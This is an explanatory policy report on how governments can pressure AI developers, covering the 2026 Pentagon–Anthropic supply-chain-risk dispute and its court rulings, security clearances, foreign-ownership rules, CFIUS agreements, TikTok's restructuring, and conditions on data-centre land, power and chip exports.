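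On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services in a memorandum requiring them to include "any lawful use" language.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because he was threatening to ban Claude as a danger while also treating it as indispensable.

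Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even for civilian purposes. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days.

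Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

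### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after the ban. The excerpts it published allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, as Hegseth's memorandum requires. They also bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. An amendment a few days later ruled out intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans.

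The weapons clause holds the Pentagon to rules that it and Congress have made, whereas Anthropic's exclusion would also have forbidden uses that those rules allow. The surveillance clause is closer to what Anthropic wanted, though its reach depends largely on what counts as "intentional". OpenAI also kept some technical safeguards. Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken the business from Anthropic.

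### Two statutes and the findings they require

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, each of which lets it exclude a supplier of sensitive information technology without the usual procedure for barring contractors. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
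| What that person might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same first two acts, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What Hegseth had to find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent national security interest if he acts before hearing the company |
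| Result in court | Unlawful | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later recounted a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. A commander might then have to wait for the company's answer during a battle. Amodei replied that the exclusions covered broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports.

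Thayer (2026) makes a broader argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier becoming essential to military missions while keeping control over lawful uses, which leaves commanders unsure what their own software will do.

Anthropic answered much of this with evidence that it cannot change a model or shut it down after delivery, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before use. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed Claude Gov model. But the Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. Testers might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. The Pentagon faces the same risk with any developer whose models it cannot retrain or fully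 inspect, and it conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models.

### The rulings

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | US District Court, Northern District of California | Suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the § 3252 designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, but sped up the case |
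| 27 August | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found the measures unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one |

In August, Judge Lin held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage and hacking, not open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He gave Congress no account of the milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, instead of the intelligence under secretary. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial dealings. Lin also found that the measures violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She rejected only a separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

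The D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the word "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company manipulates a product when it trains a model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The judges also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

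Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", she read it as covering only hostile or deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. Her concern also applies to the other leading developers, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review adds that a software company able to cut off customers who do not pay might also qualify for designation.

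The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin cited the timing and Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance". Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing Pentagon business, and concluded that its refusal of the contract term had caused the ban. The evidence could support both accounts, since Anthropic's public statements were largely about that refusal.

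On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. He based this forecast on three major cases since 2018, which is a small sample.

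### What became of the ban

The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The ban's limits within defence contracting are also unclear, because the standard clause covers products a contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review questions whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude remain exposed unless Anthropic wins.

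Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic anyway. In April, Anthropic briefed agencies on Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. The military had also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refused to support, which does not rule out other uses.

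### What the Pentagon gained

Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions during ordinary negotiations, but the ultimatum and the ban did not remove the last two. In November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms also forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The court record describes only two remaining restrictions, so either he was describing those two very broadly or he had other terms in mind.

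The Pentagon got a replacement supplier, OpenAI, that accepted "all lawful purposes", but the Pentagon also accepted OpenAI's wording on surveillance and weapons. This suggests that it objected less to a contract mentioning these subjects than to a supplier setting limits stricter than the law. The ban's effect on other developers' terms is less clear, because Hegseth claimed before the ban that they had raised no such concerns, and his January memorandum already required them to accept any lawful use.

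In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, published a draft contract clause that would extend the same approach beyond the Pentagon. The clause would require AI suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, and would bar the systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Because the ban on refusals would affect a model's training and filters, a developer might have to build a separate version for the government.

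Government agency contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its share prospectus as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. But Anthropic told the California court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the agreement's average yearly value, because defence contractors and their suppliers might also stop buying from it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

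Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions, but investors do not seem deterred. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. Anthropic went public in November at almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors would have found the same threat much harder to resist.

### Why a customer cannot easily hold a release

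A customer has some power over the terms of its own purchases, but little over sales to everyone else. If the Pentagon refuses to buy a new model because it considers the model dangerous, the developer can still release it to the public. A supply-chain designation would keep the model out of certain government systems and contracts, but not off the market. The June export controls had a far wider effect, leading Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

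The threat of losing government contracts would do little to delay a profitable release. If a new model would raise a developer's sales by a fifth, a 30-day delay would cost about 1.6 percent of a year's revenue, which is more than Anthropic earns from all its agency contracts. Hegseth's threat to cut off every company that dealt with Anthropic might have been strong enough to force a delay, but the government could not find a statute to support it.

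A government could instead negotiate a contract that delays model releases before it becomes a major customer. For example, it could pay for early access to each new model and a promise not to release the model until testing ends. The developer would agree only if it thought the contract was worth the delay. If the developer broke its promise, the government could cancel the contract and claim damages, but it would need a quick court order to stop the release.

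## Facility clearances and foreign-ownership agreements

A developer that wants classified contracts needs a facility clearance, a US government finding that the company may have access to classified information. To get and keep one, it must let officials inspect its premises, vet its senior managers and object to its foreign investors. Few customers have this much access to a supplier, but the clearance is meant to protect government secrets and gives officials no authority over the company's commercial models.

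### Getting and losing a clearance

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, because the company needs classified information for a contract or a bid. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires the company to be organised under US law, be located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct, and pose no "unacceptable risk to national security interests" in the government's judgment. For most defence contractors, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes that judgment.

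Three company officials need personal clearances at the same level as the company's own clearance: the senior manager responsible for the facility, a security officer, and the person who runs the insider-threat programme. eCFR's *Procedures* adds that other people with influence over the company must either get clearances or accept a board resolution excluding them from classified information. The senior manager cannot be excluded this way. If the manager fails the background check, the company must appoint someone else or go without its clearance, which gives the government something close to a veto over one senior job. A developer whose chief executive could not get a clearance might avoid the problem by moving its classified work to a subsidiary with its own senior manager.

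Inspectors usually give notice but may arrive unannounced, and they can examine any area the company controls. The company must report suspected espionage to the FBI. It must also tell its security agency about lost classified information, damaging information about cleared employees, and changes of ownership or senior management. If it begins talks that could give a foreign investor control, it must report them while they are under way. None of these duties covers the ordinary safety tests of a commercial model.

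If the government invalidates a clearance, the company cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, though it may continue existing ones if the agency concerned agrees. If the government revokes the clearance, the company must also return or dispose of its classified material. In either case, the company can still train models, sell them to the public and publish their weights. Officials who wanted to delay a release could therefore threaten only the developer's classified business, which is a small part of the largest developers' sales.

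The rules offer slightly more support for a change request. In the section on foreign ownership, the government reserves the right to impose "any security method, safeguard, or restriction" it considers necessary to protect classified information and the performance of classified contracts. An official might argue that a model's refusals harm a classified contract. But the section deals with risks from foreign owners, so the argument would be weak if the company had no foreign owner. Any developer could also avoid the demand by giving up its clearance.

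### Who works on classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* adds Oracle. It also reports that Reflection had not yet released a model, so an agreement does not prove that a company's AI is in use. Anthropic's Claude had been one of the few models in classified settings, largely through Maven, a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir. As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

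These announcements do not disclose which developers hold facility clearances, and companies are not allowed to use a clearance in their advertising. A model's presence on a classified network does not show that its developer is cleared, because a cleared contractor can host a model whose developer never sees the classified data. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle almost certainly hold clearances, since they supply secure computing as well as models. It is less clear whether a start-up such as Reflection does.

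Newer suppliers said the Pentagon now brings their products onto secret and top-secret systems in under three months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The process used to take 18 months or longer and sped up after the quarrel with Anthropic, which suggests that much of the earlier delay reflected the Pentagon's priorities rather than legal requirements. Officials who can take either three months or 18 have considerable leverage over a start-up waiting for its first classified contract.

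The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, rather than the companies' facility clearances, determine how it may use their models. Google's contract reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*.

### The five FOCI measures

A company can lose its clearance because of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest could use its power over management to expose classified information or harm a classified contract, even if it has never tried to. The rules on eCFR list five main ways to deal with foreign shareholders, and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains when the agency uses each.

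| Measure | Foreign owner's position | Who sits on the board | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director (for example, holds 10%) | The existing directors | Access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | May name a director but does not control the company (for example, holds 25%) | The owner's director and at least one cleared outside director | Access to classified and export-controlled information |
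| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared company officers, and one or two directors for the owner | The same access, and any majority on the board |
| Proxy agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | Three proxy holders and any directors they elect | Its votes on everything except five major matters |
| Voting trust | Effectively owns or controls the company | Three trustees and any directors they elect | The same votes, and legal title to its shares |

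Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens who live in the United States, hold security clearances and have no previous connection to the company or its foreign owner. The government must approve the proxy holders and trustees.

Every measure except the board resolution also requires the company's board to form a government security committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any company officers on the board who hold clearances. The foreign owner's representatives normally cannot join. The committee ensures that the company protects classified information, and it investigates and reports breaches. The security officer works under the committee's authority, and management needs the chairman's agreement to appoint or replace that officer. Government officials meet the committee at least once a year.

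### Why a proxy agreement changes more than a board resolution

A board resolution leaves the same directors and managers in place. The directors identify the foreign shareholder, declare that the shareholder does not need classified information and can be denied access to it, and certify each year that this remains true. An investor with 10 percent of the company can still vote its shares and call the chief executive about the next product.

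Under a proxy agreement, proxy holders vote the foreign owner's shares and elect the other directors, who choose the executives, so executives no longer depend on the owner for their jobs. The owner's staff may not make routine business visits, and the company must be able to survive without the owner. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owner loses formal authority and much of the information it would need to exercise real authority. The owner may still consult the proxy holders, who need its approval to sell a substantial part of the company, pledge its shares, merge it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy.

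Little of this authority passes to the government. Officials approve the proxy holders, but the holders run the business as directors who owe their duties to the company. The rules exclude anyone with a previous connection to the company, so the managers, who know the business best, probably gain the most real authority. A proxy agreement might make a foreign-owned AI developer more independent of its owner without giving the US government more control over it.

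Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps its directors and a direct voice in the business. On a board of seven, with three outside directors and two company officers, the owner would have two seats. The outside directors are there mainly to protect classified work, so the owner could argue for releasing a model early and might win over the officers. The company may also need a government finding, known as a national interest determination, before it can access top-secret and certain other sensitive information. A company under a proxy agreement does not need one.

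### A developer with a Gulf investor

Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund buys shares in a cleared American AI developer. Lawyers writing in Corporate Compliance Insights say a foreign holding can require FOCI measures once it reaches 5 percent. If the fund held 6 percent and no board seat, a board resolution would probably be enough. If it held 15 percent and a seat, it would probably need a security control agreement, though its director could still vote on whether to release a commercial model. If it held 55 percent, the options would be a special security agreement or one of the two arrangements that take away its votes.

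The percentages are only a rough guide. The same lawyers note that a veto over board decisions can call for stronger measures even when the holding is small, so a fund with a 6 percent stake and a veto over the developer's budget might require more than a board resolution. Ownership by a foreign government is also a listed risk factor, so a state fund could face stricter terms than a private investor with a stake of the same size.

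The Gulf state might also lend to the developer, buy its services or host its data centres. The government can then ask the developer to change its loans and contracts, reduce its foreign income, or separate the unit that does classified work. The developer might have to renegotiate a profitable data-centre deal to keep its clearance. This is probably the most that the FOCI rules can affect its commercial AI business, and they still give officials no say over what it releases.

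DCSA gives the security committee oversight of export-controlled matters as well as classified ones. If the Commerce Department put the developer's new commercial model under export controls, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, the committee would have to help keep the model from the fund's staff. The power to restrict the model would still come from the export order.

### CFIUS agreements and their penalties

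The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, as well as some smaller investments, even if the company does no classified work. Control can come through board seats, proxy votes, a special share or a contract, according to eCFR's *Control*, and it counts even if no one uses it. If the company also has a clearance, CFIUS and the clearance agency review the investment in parallel.

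CFIUS can let a risky deal proceed if the parties sign a mitigation agreement. Like a FOCI agreement, it may require a security director and a board security committee, and it often also requires an outside monitor or auditor. It can protect customer data or unclassified technology. Parties that breach it risk more than losing government work, because CFIUS can fine them, seek a court order, demand a plan to repair the damage or, in some cases, reopen its review of the deal.

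When T-Mobile was merging with Sprint in 2018, it signed an agreement because the combined company would have a large foreign owner. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and was slow to report some incidents. CFIUS fined T-Mobile $60 million in 2024, by far its largest penalty up to then, according to White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments*.

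T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger. According to Sweeting in Total Telecom, the company said that information from a small number of law-enforcement requests went to the wrong agency but never left the law-enforcement community. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security, but too little is public to judge which account is right. The fine was less than 0.1% of T-Mobile's annual revenue of around $80 billion, and it came three years after the last violation.

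In another 2024 case, a company's majority shareholders arranged to remove all its independent directors. That left the security director's post vacant and the security committee defunct, and the company paid $8.5 million. A proxy agreement guards against this better, because the owner no longer has the votes to replace directors.

CFIUS could in principle require a developer to delay releases as a condition of approving a foreign investment, but its conditions have to address a risk that the investment creates. It could therefore act on the risk that a Gulf fund would copy the model weights, but not on the risk that a model would help hackers, which exists whoever owns the developer. The US Steel agreement suggests that the government can interpret this requirement loosely when the parties badly want approval.

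### TikTok and the licensed algorithm

In 2024, Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Congress feared that China's government could use the algorithm that selects videos to influence Americans. The joint venture that took over in January 2026 resembles a CFIUS arrangement but rests on the 2024 law and an executive order. Apart from who owns the business, it largely follows Project Texas, ByteDance's earlier offer of American data storage, an independent board and code inspections, according to Fortune (2026).

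ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of TikTok's US joint venture. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake, and MGX hold 15 percent each. *Oracle and Silver Lake lead $14 billion rescue of TikTok US operations* (Çelebi, 2026) describes MGX as owned by the Emirati state. The venture has a seven-member, majority-American board, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The venture decides on content moderation and will retrain the algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud.

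An independent director chairs the venture's security committee, but an MGX executive also sits on it. A FOCI agreement would normally bar him because he works for a foreign shareholder. The 2024 law targeted Chinese influence, which may explain why officials accepted an Emirati investor's executive on the committee. Oracle is a shareholder, the cloud provider and the "trusted security partner" that helps check the code, so it is not the disinterested monitor a CFIUS agreement might require.

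The Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* describes a December memo in which TikTok's chief executive said ByteDance would keep the rights to the algorithm and license it to the venture for a fee. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* that the licence might forbid the venture to remove content controls that China requires. Even if it does not, retraining the algorithm on American data might leave an existing bias in place. They want the venture to publish the licence and let outside researchers test the app.

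Senator Edward Markey raised similar doubts in a letter to the venture in May. The law had called for an end to any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, and Markey (2026) argues that the licence is such a relationship. He cites a Justice Department official's declaration that TikTok's algorithms contain about two billion lines of code, which Oracle estimated would take three years to review. Even a complete review might not distinguish a malicious adjustment from an ordinary commercial one. Markey also imagines ByteDance hiding a harmful change in an urgent security update. The venture would then have to choose between installing the update unchecked and leaving users exposed while it checked.

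According to the Atlantic Council article, the structure probably matters little, because China can run influence campaigns on American platforms and buy similar data from brokers. That is a good reason not to expect the venture to end Chinese influence online, but it does not settle who controls TikTok's algorithm. The American shareholders can outvote ByteDance, but ByteDance knows far more about the system it built, and the terms on which the shareholders may change that system are not public. An American company that licensed a foreign AI model would face a harder version of this problem, because nobody can yet read a model's weights as an engineer reads code. The company would need the right to retrain the model as well as a majority on the board.

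## Conditions on land, power and chips

A developer with no classified contracts and no foreign owner still needs a site for its processors and enough electricity to run them. A government can attach conditions if it leases the land, controls the power connection or licenses the export of the chips. Those conditions affect deployment or safeguards only if they cover models as well as sites and hardware.

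A government has the most leverage before construction, when it can refuse a site or ask for almost any term. It still can't ask for more than the site is worth to a company that could build elsewhere, and a developer that walks away at this stage loses little more than the cost of its bid. Once the developer has signed and built, the lease limits what the government may demand. The developer is also more exposed by then because it cannot move the building, so its lenders will want the lease to list the grounds for termination.

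### Two orders on federal land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It required the defense and energy secretaries each to look for at least three federal sites for frontier AI data centres. Companies would own what they built there. They had to describe the training they planned before they could win a lease. The secretaries had to include certain terms in the leases as far as the law allowed.

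Several of these terms concerned models. Tenants had to follow government standards for protecting model weights against theft. Owners and operators of the data centres had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested models, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". They also had to take part in recurring assessments of the models' implications for national security, and to offer the government access to the models for national security work on terms at least as favourable to it as market rates.

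The evaluations would have told officials more about new models, perhaps before release. But the order did not require models to pass a test or releases to wait for the results, so it gave the government no way to enforce a hold request. The access term did not support a change request either. It let the government become a customer and called for "appropriate safeguards" without saying who would choose them.

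President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. The White House objected to its "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), but the revocation also removed the terms on security and evaluation. The replacement, Executive Order 14318 (*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025), offers federal land, faster permits and financial support to large data centres, and sets no conditions on the models they train.

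The new order also directs agencies to presume, for environmental reviews, that paying less than half of a project's cost does not give them substantial control over it. A $10 billion data centre could receive $4.9 billion in federal loans and grants and still fall under that presumption. An agency could still negotiate control rights in return for the money, but the order does not direct it to.

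No Energy Department lease included the January terms, because the department did not invite bids until September. If it had signed leases before the revocation, the terms would still have bound the tenants by contract unless both sides agreed to drop them. A president who wants conditions to outlast his term therefore needs signed leases as well as an order.

### What the Energy Department asks of its tenants

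In April 2025, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* listed 16 possible sites. The department chose four of them. It invited proposals for Idaho National Laboratory on 9 September, for Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina on 30 September, and for Paducah in Kentucky on 31 October, according to Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*.

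The Department of Energy's Oak Ridge invitation, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), covers about 245 acres, partly on the site of a wartime uranium enrichment plant. Its detailed lease requirements differ sharply from those of the January order.

| Subject | Terms the January 2025 order called for | Oak Ridge requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Government standards covering the site, equipment and model weights | A plan for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks, which the department can make stricter later |
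| Testing models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None listed |
| Government use | Access to models for national security | None required; bidders may offer computing time to researchers |
| Investors | Reports on funding, and limits on investors who pose a security risk | Majority US ownership and control, with continuing checks on foreign influence |
| Electricity | New clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | New generation of any kind, or a plan to work with a new project nearby |
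| Chips | A share made in the US, or a plan to qualify such chips | Disclosure of certain equipment from countries of concern |

Most of the Oak Ridge conditions concern the building and its owner. The tenant needs written approval to sublet, transfer the lease or pledge it as collateral. Officials may enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. When the lease ends, the tenant must demolish what it built and restore the land, unless the government chooses to keep the buildings, which it can do without paying. The tenant must also post a bond for the demolition.

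The rules on foreign influence are among the strictest. The tenant has 15 business days to report a change that makes its earlier disclosures inaccurate. It must give advance notice of new directors, and its updated list of the board must include any observers and their rights. The department may end the lease if it finds a serious risk that the tenant cannot reduce, and the tenant cannot appeal the decision.

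Neither the lease requirements nor the list of possible mandatory clauses mentions testing or releasing a model. The security plan comes closest to covering models, since stolen weights are an obvious cyber risk. The department can demand more protection during the lease and terminate the lease if a significant risk remains, which gives it a limited directive right over security at the site. It would be much harder to apply the phrase "security risks associated with the Project" to what customers later do with a model.

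Another clause forbids activities that endanger the health and safety of the workforce, the community or the government. A judge would probably read it as covering physical hazards such as fires and leaks, because it appears in a list of land uses that would disrupt a federal site, beside structures that weaken site security. That reading would exclude training a model able to design a pathogen, though an official might argue that the clause covers it. The right of entry is similarly limited, because an inspector can't learn anything about a model by looking at the servers it runs on.

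The way the department scores bids gives companies little reason to offer stronger terms. The payment to the government and the bidder's finances count most. The security plan falls under the project plan, one of the two least important factors.

The department could still negotiate terms on models into a final lease. In the solicitation, it reserves the right to add any terms needed to comply with the law and department policy, so a policy that required model testing would give officials a basis for asking for it. They would need to ask early, because a developer may train several generations of models before its lease comes up for renewal. At the Idaho site, the department expects construction to take one or two years and operation to last at least ten, with renewals after a formal review, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*.

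In July 2026, the government could still ask for such terms at Savannah River. NNSA, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, had chosen the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre, but had not made a final award (NNSA, 2026). Amentum is not a frontier developer, so a condition in its lease would bind a developer only if Amentum passed it on to its customers.

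### Cutting the power

A data centre's electricity is easier to cut off than its land. Texas's Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies to customers that need 75 megawatts or more at one site. Those that connect after 2025 must install equipment that lets the grid's operators disconnect them if a shortage makes power cuts necessary. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, can also tell large customers with backup generators to use them or reduce consumption as an emergency develops.

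The law protects the electricity supply to homes and hospitals. It doesn't authorise ERCOT to disconnect a data centre because of the model it is training or running, and ERCOT would have no way to decide when to do so, because its instruments measure only power use. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts could be forecasting the weather, answering customers' questions or training a model that finds software flaws. Large training runs make power use rise and fall in a recognisable pattern, as thousands of chips calculate and then pause together, but the pattern doesn't reveal what the model is learning.

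Cutting the power would also have a limited effect on a dangerous project. Developers save their progress during training. If a company saves every hour, a six-hour cut would delay it by at most about seven hours, and backup generators may prevent even that. After training, the company can run a copy of the weights in another data centre on another grid. The cut would also disrupt every other customer in the building, including any using AI to defend against an attack.

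In August 2026, the governor of Texas paused new grid connections for data centres. Such a pause blocks projects that are waiting for power, and a long one could delay the next generation of models by limiting the computing power available to train them. But it does not distinguish between cautious and reckless developers. Data centres that are already connected can keep running, so a pause may even help established developers against newcomers. Companies can also avoid it by generating their own electricity. The Savannah River plan, for example, includes about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power.

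### Chip licences for the Gulf

The United States has another form of leverage over data centres abroad, because exporting the most advanced AI chips to many countries requires a US licence. The Commerce Department can limit a licence to a named buyer, place and quantity, and attach other conditions. In November 2025, it authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

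The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. US law generally keeps export licences confidential, so the public knows the conditions mainly from such announcements. When the two governments agreed on a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the department said American companies would operate its data centres. The Emirates also promised to do more to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to invest in US data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates.

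The department's 2024 scheme for trusted foreign data centres is a better example of detailed conditions. Applicants had to disclose their owners and their current and likely customers, describe their physical and digital security, keep records of their chips and accept visits from US officials. These terms let officials see where the chips are and who is paying to use them. They are meant mainly to keep chips and computing power away from China and other rivals, and they do not make the release of a model depend on its safety.

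Officials can detect missing hardware by comparing delivery records with the chips in the building. Misuse by a remote customer is harder to find. A Chinese company could rent the chips through a firm registered elsewhere, and inspectors would still find every chip in place. The government would have to rely on the operator's customer checks and records, or on a tip from an insider. It has traditionally posted only about a dozen export control officers abroad.

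The department can impose a civil fine for each violation of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the chips cost $50,000 each, a shipment of 35,000 would be worth $1.75 billion and the fine could reach $3.5 billion. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The department can also revoke a licence and cut a company off from other American exports. For a venture that needs new chips every few years, losing future shipments is probably the most credible threat, but it would not disable the chips already installed.

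### When the developer moves the work

Suppose a developer is training a model at a federal site, and training has 20 days left when the lease comes up for renewal. The government agrees to renew only if the developer waits 30 days before releasing any model that finishes training there, so that the government can test it.

The developer also has 50,000 chips of the same kind on private land. To continue there, it needs to copy the weights and the rest of the training state, about 14 terabytes, which would take about 19 minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. Engineers may need a few days to adapt the run to the smaller site, where the remaining work would take 40 days instead of 20. Moving would therefore delay the model by a little over 20 days, compared with 30 days for staying. If the private site had 100,000 idle chips, moving would delay the model only by the few days of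 adaptation.

The government could make this harder by drafting the condition to cover any model trained wholly or partly at the site, wherever the developer finishes or releases it. Moving the last 20 days of training elsewhere would then not avoid the condition, though the developer could still train its next model at another site. The January 2025 order used similar language for its evaluations, which covered models developed, modified, run or stored at a site.

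The government also has to bind the right company. If its tenant only rents out computing power, ending the lease would punish the tenant and its other customers while the developer ran its model somewhere else. The government could avoid this by requiring the developer to sign the condition before getting any computing time, and by reserving the right to seek a court order if the developer breaks it. The US government could put the same condition into its leases and chip export licences, but a developer could still avoid both by training on private land in the United States.

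## Operating licences in nuclear power and telecommunications

A developer can escape conditions on a site or a chip shipment by working elsewhere, but moving would not help it escape a licence requirement that applied to the work itself. An operating licence permits an activity subject to conditions, inspection and orders for as long as the activity lasts. Anyone who runs a power reactor in the United States needs one, regardless of who owns the land or paid for the equipment. The AI laws in force in Europe and the United States impose duties on frontier developers but do not require a licence for each model, so the best evidence of what such a licence could do comes from other industries.

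### The American reactor licence

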